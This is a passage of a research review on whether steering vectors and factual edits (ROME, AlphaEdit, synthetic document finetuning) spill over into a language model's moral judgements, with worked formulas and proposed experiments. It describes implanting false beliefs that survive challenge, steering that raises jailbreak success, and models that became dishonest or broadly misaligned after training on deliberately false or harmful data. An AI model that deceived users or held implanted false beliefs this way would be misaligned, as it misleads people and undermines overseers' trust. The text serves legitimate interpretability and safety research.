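W estimates what the steering vector v_i becomes a few layers later, and the probe measures how much of behaviour j the result contains. Swapping i and j changes both the vector and the probe, so the predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j can differ from that of steering j on i.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for held-out steered behaviours. The last row shows how well repeated measurements agree with each other, which sets a ceiling on that correlation.

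| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the propagation map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the propagation map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Repeat measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The propagation map improved the forecast in all three models, which is evidence that the intervening layers change what a steering vector does. The forecasts are still far below the ceiling. Using the actual change in activations instead of the change W predicts helped little, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes.

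The method is more useful for predicting the sign of an effect. Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, it got the sign right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The size of an effect depends mainly on which behaviour one measures, because some behaviours change under almost any steering. The measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15 per cent.

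Applying this method to truth and morality would require a probe for moral judgement. If that probe partly measured tone, a change in tone would appear in the forecast as a moral side effect.

### Why word ratings fit the hypothesis better

Cosine similarity between directions predicted spillover in the word-rating experiments by Kozlowski and colleagues and by Kozlowski and Boutyline. But those experiments steered a single word and measured a choice between two antonyms, which is a much narrower test than measuring spillover in free writing.

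Ong and colleagues steered at every token and scored whole responses. A small steering effect can build up over a long response, because each sentence becomes input for the next. A model steered towards initiative might offer an example, then explain it, and so score higher on several other behaviours. The angle between two directions at one layer does not measure this build-up.

The word task also makes reading and steering more alike, because the steering axes come from antonyms and the answers are antonyms. The direction that moves a word towards "soft" is therefore likely to resemble the one that makes "soft" a probable answer. Averaging over 360 words removes much of the noise too.

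The choice of scale can also hide spillover. In Qwen3-1.7B, many effects looked close to zero when measured as changes in probability, because the unsteered probabilities were already near 0 or 1. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured changes in log-odds instead, the cluster around zero disappeared.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The angle between a truth direction and a valence direction may help predict how steering along one affects a single-word rating on the other, but it is a poor predictor of what the model will write when someone asks for advice.

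### Subtracting the overlap

*Orthogonalization* is the obvious remedy if overlap causes side effects. With b scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

a′ = a − (a·b)b.

For example, if a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, 0), their cosine is 0.6, and the corrected vector is (0, 0.8). It is 20 per cent shorter than a, so researchers may want to scale it back up. With a cosine of 0.87, the corrected vector would be half as long as a.

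Later layers can partly undo the correction. Suppose they add half of the second coordinate to the first, and the model then expresses B in proportion to the first coordinate. The original vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1, 0.8), and the corrected vector (0, 0.8) becomes (0.4, 0.8). Orthogonalization has therefore reduced the effect on B from 1 to 0.4 rather than to 0.

In this example, the vector that doesn't change B is (−0.4, 0.8), which becomes (0, 0.8) at the later layer. Its cosine with b at the steered layer is −0.45, so it isn't perpendicular to b there. A real model is nonlinear, so the right correction may also vary from prompt to prompt.

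### Where orthogonalization helps

Some side effects depend on the steering vector's overlap with other directions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined steering vectors that changed the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction consistently reduced this side effect in Qwen models, so the component causes part of it.

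Yet in an analysis of 26 directions in Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction correlated at only 0.01 to 0.24 with its effect on refusal. Both findings can be true, because overlap can contribute to a vector's side effects without predicting which of many vectors has the largest side effects. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since Ong and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

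Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used a related method to steer two traits at once. They write an activation as

h = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r,

where u₁ and u₂ are the two steering directions and r is perpendicular to both. They then set z₁ and z₂ to chosen values instead of adding a fixed amount. In Llama-2-7B, they tried to make the model warmer and less sycophantic:

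| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both traits, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both traits, their method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The method recovered some of the warmth that ordinary steering had destroyed, but the model was still less warm than before steering.

Their other results suggest that much of the benefit comes from setting values rather than from orthogonalization. They measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the steering of a second, strongly correlated trait. The average variation fell from 1.51 with ordinary addition to 0.83 with the full method. Setting each trait in turn, without orthogonalization, gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second. Orthogonalization removed this dependence on order. For wealth-seeking and myopia, whose directions were already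 almost perpendicular, setting values without orthogonalization produced nearly all of the reduction.

In a test with vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the true answer on 63 per cent of TruthfulQA questions without steering. This rose to 84 per cent when the researchers set the values directly, but only to 78.5 per cent when they also orthogonalized the directions.

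Personality traits are a more favourable case. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found roughly perpendicular vectors for many traits, and adding or subtracting them changed questionnaire scores as expected. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. But some vectors overlapped, such as those for "nervous" and "careless".

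### Crosstalk without overlap

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure of orthogonalization. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated habits, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the model showed neither habit.

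The researchers then steered the model towards the first habit. At the most effective layers and strengths, the second habit appeared in up to 70 per cent of responses for Ducky, and in up to 60 and 90 per cent for two other characters. Steering a model that had not been trained on the documents did not produce the second habit.

They next subtracted the second habit's direction from the steering vector. The second habit clearly persisted, appearing in up to 60 per cent of responses for Ducky and 70 and 80 per cent for the others. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and each habit had only ten test questions, so differences of 10 points mean little.

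A likely explanation is that the first habit activates what the model has learned about the character, and later layers then produce the second habit. Telling the model to adopt the first habit, without any steering, also brought out the second in 45 to 56 per cent of responses. Accuracy and kindness could be linked in the same way if training text often describes people who have both. Because the researchers implanted these couplings deliberately, the experiment shows that crosstalk can survive orthogonalization but doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary models.

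Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model with five vectors, representing autonomy, tool use, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. The vectors were nearly perpendicular from the start, and no two had a cosine above 0.086. All five still made the model ask its user for help less often, even the deference vector, which should have made it ask more often.

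This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the vectors came from different layers, which makes the cosines between them hard to interpret. The tool-use and risk vectors are the best comparison because they came from the same layer, and their cosine was −0.065. But Yap counted a model as autonomous whenever it didn't ask for help, even if it did nothing. In the risk vector's best condition, the model used no tools in 70 per cent of scenarios, up from 38 per cent without steering, so some of the shared effect may be damage to the model. The autonomy and tool-use vectors did increase useful actions, but the autonomy vector produced much more code while the tool-use vector mostly produced web searches.

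### What the benchmarks measure

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects on truthfulness and moral judgement directly. They used five steering methods to reduce refusals, hallucinations or bias in three small models, then ran tests from all the other categories. Their overall measure of side effects is the root mean square change:

√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²).

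If a morality score falls by 0.20 and three other scores stay the same, the result is 0.10. Improvements count as much as losses, so the individual test scores are more informative.

Removing refusals affected nearly every test, including TruthfulQA, and lowered accuracy on everyday moral dilemmas by up to 26 per cent. This drop was severe in Llama-3.1-8B but negligible in Qwen-2.5-7B, which is evidence against a fixed link between refusal and morality. Steering against hallucinations shifted political answers by up to 25 per cent to the right in some cases and up to 28 per cent to the left in others. Reasoning scores hardly changed.

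One kind of hallucination in the study is an answer that contradicts the text in the prompt. In some of these questions, the text is false and the model must repeat its claim. A direction learned from such examples partly represents faithfulness to the prompt rather than truth, so the hallucination results do not establish that truthfulness affects moral and political judgement.

Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled those the steering was designed for. This usually reduced side effects without making steering less effective. But when they used this method to reduce how often Llama-3.1-8B contradicted its prompt, the model still became more biased, less accurate on moral dilemmas and more likely to answer harmful requests.

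*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects, and any steering method that made a model express the target concept more strongly than a good prompt did also caused more side effects. The paper's tests include TruthfulQA, but none measures moral judgement or sentiment. *SteeringSafety* has no sentiment test either.

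Yang and colleagues found one sign of specific crosstalk. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the gains. General damage should lower scores whichever direction is used.

### Before calling a vector specific

Specificity is a claim about behaviour, so a low cosine can't establish it. Someone who wants to claim that a truth vector leaves morality and sentiment alone should measure at least the following:

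- **The intended effect and the largest unintended one.** Yap divides the first by the second, and none of the five vectors scored above 1.
- **The effect of other steering vectors on the same tests.** Random directions are too easy a comparison, since they changed almost nothing in Ong's experiment while vectors for real behaviours changed a great deal. If moral judgements move just as much under a vector for brevity, the effect isn't specific to truth.
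- **Both signs of steering.** If D(α) is the change in a moral score at strength α, then [D(α) − D(−α)]/2 is the part that reverses with the direction, and [D(α) + D(−α)]/2 is the part that doesn't. General damage mostly appears in the second part.
- **Free writing as well as forced choices.** Forced choices need log-odds, and written answers need separate scores for accuracy, moral judgement, tone and coherence.
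- **Unfamiliar prompts.** In Gemma-2-2B, 11 of 13 methods that Yang and colleagues compared did more harm to the relevance of answers in other languages than in English.
- **The smallest effect the test could detect.** For Ong and colleagues this was typically 0.10 to 0.12 points on the four-point scale. Without such a figure, "no side effect" may only mean that the sample was too small.

Anyone who orthogonalizes a vector has to repeat all of these tests afterwards. The full matrix of 67 behaviours took about 128,000 responses per model. A matrix for truth, valence and morality would be only three by three, with six possible side effects, but none of these studies measured all six.

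## Can a belief be edited without changing values?

A belief edit changes a model's weights, so its side effects persist, whereas steering lasts only while it is applied. Suppose an edit makes a model treat a common painkiller as lethal. The model should now rate giving it to a child as wrong. This is *inference*, because the verdict depends on the edited fact. If the model also rates people who keep a lost wallet more harshly, that is *leakage*. Only leakage is evidence that the model's beliefs and values are entangled.

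The same distinction applies when a model learns something from its prompt. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, telling four models that a headline was true changed the tone of their replies much less than telling them it was false. This is probably inference, since people have no reason to fear a disaster that didn't happen.

Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the unedited model to rate a list of acts with and without assuming the new fact. Acts whose ratings change belong in a test of inference, and the rest can be used to test for leakage.

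### How a rank-one edit leaks

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that edits a belief by changing a single matrix. It relies on the paper's finding that middle feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, help a model recall facts at the last token of a subject's name.

The last matrix in such a layer, W, acts like a lookup table. It takes a vector k, called a key, and produces an output Wk, which the model adds to the residual stream. For the Space Needle, this output helps the model to say "Seattle". To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output v* that makes "Paris" likely, then changes W so that k produces v*. Among all the matrices that do this, it chooses the one that least disturbs the outputs for typical keys:

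Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (k·C⁻¹k)

Here C records how strongly the numbers in a key vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text. For a different input with key k′, the output changes by (Ŵ − W)k′. If m is a value direction of length 1, such as a moral or valence direction, the change along m is

leak = [m·(v* − Wk)] × [(C⁻¹k)·k′ / (k·C⁻¹k)].

The first bracket is the *value shift*, the amount by which the edit moves its own subject along m. The second is the *key overlap*, the fraction of the edit that another input receives, which equals 1 when k′ = k. If either is zero, the edit does not move the other input along m at this layer.

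For example, let m = (0, 1) and v* − Wk = (4, −2), so the value shift is −2. Let k = (1, 2), and let C have 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (1, 0.5) and k·C⁻¹k = 2. The table shows the leak for three unrelated inputs:

| Key k′ | Ordinary dot product with k | Key overlap | Leak along m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| (1, −2) | −3 | 0 | 0 |

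The input at right angles to k has the largest leak, because the overlap depends on C as well as on the angle. ROME also does nothing to keep the value shift at zero. Its search for v* penalizes changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", which helps preserve what the model takes the subject to be but doesn't constrain how good or bad the subject seems.

### Two ways to block the leak

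*Null-space-constrained editing* tries to make the key overlap small. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which these keys barely vary. They then restrict the edit to those directions. If P is the matrix that keeps only this part of a key, their solution for a single first edit gives a key overlap of

(Pk)·k′ / (1 + |Pk|²).

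This is zero for any key with no component in the permitted directions. If (1, 0) is the only protected key in the example, then Pk = (0, 2), and the leak for (1, 0) changes from −1 to 0. But the unprotected key (2, −1) has an overlap of −0.4, so its leak is now +0.8. Protecting one input can therefore leave another with a leak in the opposite direction.

The protection is also approximate in practice. With so many facts, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with very little variation as unused. The keys for facts about people and places also may not cover the keys a model uses when it processes text about someone keeping a wallet.

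After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 89.5 to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and to 49.4 with ROME. Fang and colleagues also tested sentiment classification, but accuracy could stay the same even if the model rated every text slightly more negative.

The alternative is to remove the value shift by replacing v* with

v* − [m·(v* − Wk)]m.

In the example, this changes v* − Wk from (4, −2) to (4, 0), so the edit changes nothing along m at this layer, whatever the key. But the correction can also block inferences that should follow from the edit. If an edit makes the model treat a painkiller as lethal, the painkiller's representation should move towards "bad", and the correction removes that movement. Reducing the key overlap avoids this problem because the edited subject can still move along m.

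Neither method guarantees that the model's values stay the same. Later layers can turn the remaining change, (4, 0), into a change in valence. Orthogonalizing a steering vector often fails for the same reason. Attention can also carry the change from the edited subject to other tokens, and m may capture only part of how the model represents value.

### Ten edits and an apparent moral drift

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of ROME without deciding in advance what to measure. They made ten factual edits to Llama-3-8B and had the original and edited versions answer the same prompts. A language model then proposed descriptions of how the answers differed. They tested each description by having another model use it to guess which version had written new answers.

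On prompts about personality and values, an average of 41 of 135 descriptions passed this test. According to summaries of the successful descriptions, the edited model more often endorsed dominance and more readily justified harm or deception. But a standard test of the same traits, based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change. Anyone who measures only one-word answers can therefore miss a moral side effect.

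This is suggestive evidence of leakage, but the moral theme comes from a summary that the researchers didn't test separately. The descriptions that passed were only modestly useful, with an average AUROC of 0.63. The edited model also often drifted into unrelated politics, especially about Albania, Belarus and the USSR, which matched the subjects of some edits. That drift could have brought harsher language. Pope and colleagues ran no matched edits with true or emotionally neutral facts, so they can't separate a moral leak from this change of topic or from general damage to the model. Their method doesn't always find differences, however, since none of the 135 descriptions passed when they applied it to a model trained to forget Harry Potter.

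### Teaching a fact through documents

In *synthetic document finetuning*, researchers instead have a language model describe a world in which the false fact is true, then write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary text. This training can change many weights, so there is no simple formula for how much the edit leaks into the model's values.

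In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They measured *belief depth* by whether a model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it the way it represents true facts.

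AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. Prompted models used the false facts but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on documents usually used the facts and kept to them when challenged. One that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F applied this when writing software for an oven. Most of these beliefs survived a debate with another model, and even a warning to the trained model that it had just been trained on something false. Models held the obvious falsehoods less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

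Deep beliefs also make leakage harder to identify, because their legitimate consequences can extend to distant topics. The false law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

### What truth probes show about implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the original as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. Prompting changed the probe's classifications in much the same way, even though prompted models abandoned the facts more easily. A probe's classification is therefore not enough to establish that a model holds a belief deeply.

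In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B and also used 20 true facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

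Detecting an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. One probe responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary the text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than normal web text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a successful implant doesn't rule out role-play either. The probe results concern only how the model represents facts, and Slocum and colleagues didn't study moral or other normative beliefs.

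In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe new false facts without a training run for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, stating each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt before it. They then put new false facts in the same place. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on a new one without citing the prompt in 86 per cent of responses to simple questions, up from 9 per cent before training. When they translated middle-layer activations into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" were about as rare for these facts as for true ones. The method worked less well in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which usually cited the prompt.

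Their comparison also found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, but showed no such loss on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. An edit can therefore disturb unrelated judgements that ordinary benchmarks don't cover, possibly including moral ones.

### What else the documents can change

The way a model is finetuned affects how far an implanted fact spreads. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker before each synthetic document, because otherwise the model brought up the fact in unrelated conversations. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, left out both precautions in some experiments because they wanted the model to use the fact more widely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces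 in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on fewer documents, or adding more unrelated text, reduced the bias in a model's activations towards the implanted subject but also affected how strongly the model believed the fact.

General damage to the model may also change its moral ratings. Højmark and Scheurer found that gpt-oss-120b trailed off into gibberish in 2 to 10 per cent of responses, and their trained models did worse on benchmarks.

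Documents can also convey values directly. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes using them to give Gemini 3 Flash desirable traits. If documents about a false fact are gloomy or cynical, a model could learn that attitude along with the fact. That change would come from the training text and wouldn't show that the model's representations of truth and value overlap.

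### Stating a fact without believing it

The closest evidence on how a factual edit affects conduct comes from Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to accept false versions of 12 facts, one at a time, including that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. They used ordinary questions and answers rather than synthetic documents, and prepared the answers in three ways:

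- **True control:** the answers state the real outcome.
- **Instructed-false:** the model that wrote the answers had instructions to answer incorrectly and never admit it.
- **Immersive-false:** the model that wrote the answers had a coherent description of a world where the false claim was true.

The researchers removed these instructions before training, then asked the trained models open-ended questions unrelated to the fact and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. The true controls gave such answers at the original model's rate, but the instructed-false models often gave more. This increase is leakage, because a false belief about a referendum is no reason for misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

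The amount of misalignment depended on how much of the original belief survived. To measure this with a truth probe, the researchers subtracted the average score of false statements about the fact from the average score of true ones, then divided by the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. Across the instructed-false models, surviving belief correlated with misaligned answers at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. A false claim about Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than the surviving belief predicted.

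Immersive-false training caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and left most models representing the false version as the truer one. This is the opposite of what one might expect if truth and moral value simply shared a direction, since a deeper change of belief would then move values further. A better explanation is that a model trained to state what it still represents as false learns to be dishonest, and this spreads to other conduct. On that account, the misalignment comes from the conflict between belief and assertion rather than from the new belief.

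The evidence for this explanation is still correlational. The two kinds of false answer also differed enough in wording that a simple word-counting classifier could tell them apart with 89 per cent accuracy. Loss of knowledge doesn't explain the misalignment, since scores on a general knowledge test changed by only about one point for the two facts checked, but instruction following fell by five to eight points compared with the true controls.

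Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured some value-related directions before and after training in a different experiment. They trained models on thousands of wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then recorded activations on 50 neutral questions. The models moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and moved further when the answers were more wrong. These directions represent a model's own traits, so they don't show whether the model now represents a lie, a theft or a kind act as better or worse than before.

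### From bad conduct to false beliefs

There is also evidence that changing a model's values can affect its beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. It used a truth probe scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. In Llama-3.3-70B, the scores of false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators rose by 0.28, while those of neutral falsehoods barely changed.

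The advice contained false claims, so it could have changed beliefs directly. But a Qwen model showed a similar rise after training on insecure code, which contains no claims about historical atrocities. This is fairly good evidence that training a model towards harmful conduct can change how it represents morally charged facts. It doesn't follow that changing a model's belief about a fact would change its conduct.

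The study also shows why researchers should retrain their probes after an edit. Truth probes trained before and after the medical training had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. Training models deeply on historical characters reduced the average cosine to 0.40 but moved the characters' false beliefs by only 0.12 on the truth scale, so the rotation of a direction is a poor measure of how far beliefs have changed. For the misaligned models, the original probe showed a rise at least as large as the retrained one did, so that result doesn't depend on which probe is used.

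### A direct test of leakage

No published study appears to have edited one factual belief and then measured how the model represents the moral value or valence of unrelated acts. *CounterMoral* (2026) addresses the converse problem of editing moral judgements themselves. A direct test would use false facts that differ in emotional and moral content, each with a true control:

| Kind of fact | False version | True control |
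|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The Danube flows into the Adriatic. | The Danube flows into the Black Sea. |
| Unpleasant | The 1906 San Francisco earthquake killed 30,000 people. | It killed about 3,000 people. |
| Pleasant | The 1906 San Francisco earthquake killed nobody. | It killed about 3,000 people. |
| Morally charged | The builders of the Hoover Dam knowingly buried workers alive in it. | No workers lie buried in the Hoover Dam. |

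Researchers would need many facts of each kind and several training runs per fact. The true and false synthetic documents should match in number, length, style and, as far as possible, tone. A further control for rank-one edits would keep the same key but replace v* − Wk with a random vector of equal length.

They would then ask each model to rate unrelated acts, such as returning a wallet or lying to a friend, both as a number and in free writing. Since the true and false versions start from the same model, the leak is the average rating after the false edit minus the average after its true control. Ratings of related acts, such as blaming the dam's builders, would show whether inference still works. Different causes predict different patterns:

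| Cause of the change | Neutral falsehood | Unpleasant falsehood | Pleasant falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit leaks along a valence direction | Little change | Lower ratings | Higher ratings |
| The model learns to state what it doesn't believe | Change depends on surviving belief | Change depends on surviving belief | Change depends on surviving belief |
| The edit damages the model | Less consistent ratings | Less consistent ratings | Less consistent ratings |

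If morally charged falsehoods changed the ratings but equally unpleasant, morally neutral ones did not, the effect would be specific to morality. A truth probe and challenges like those Slocum and colleagues used would test how deeply each model held its new belief.

The researchers should also record activations for the unrelated acts and project them onto separate moral and valence directions, computed both before and after the edit. For ROME, they could use the formula to predict the leak for each act at the edited layer, then compare it with the change at later layers and in the ratings. If ratings changed more for acts with a larger predicted leak, the overlap between keys would be a likely cause. If ratings changed for acts with no predicted leak, the change must have arisen elsewhere in the model.
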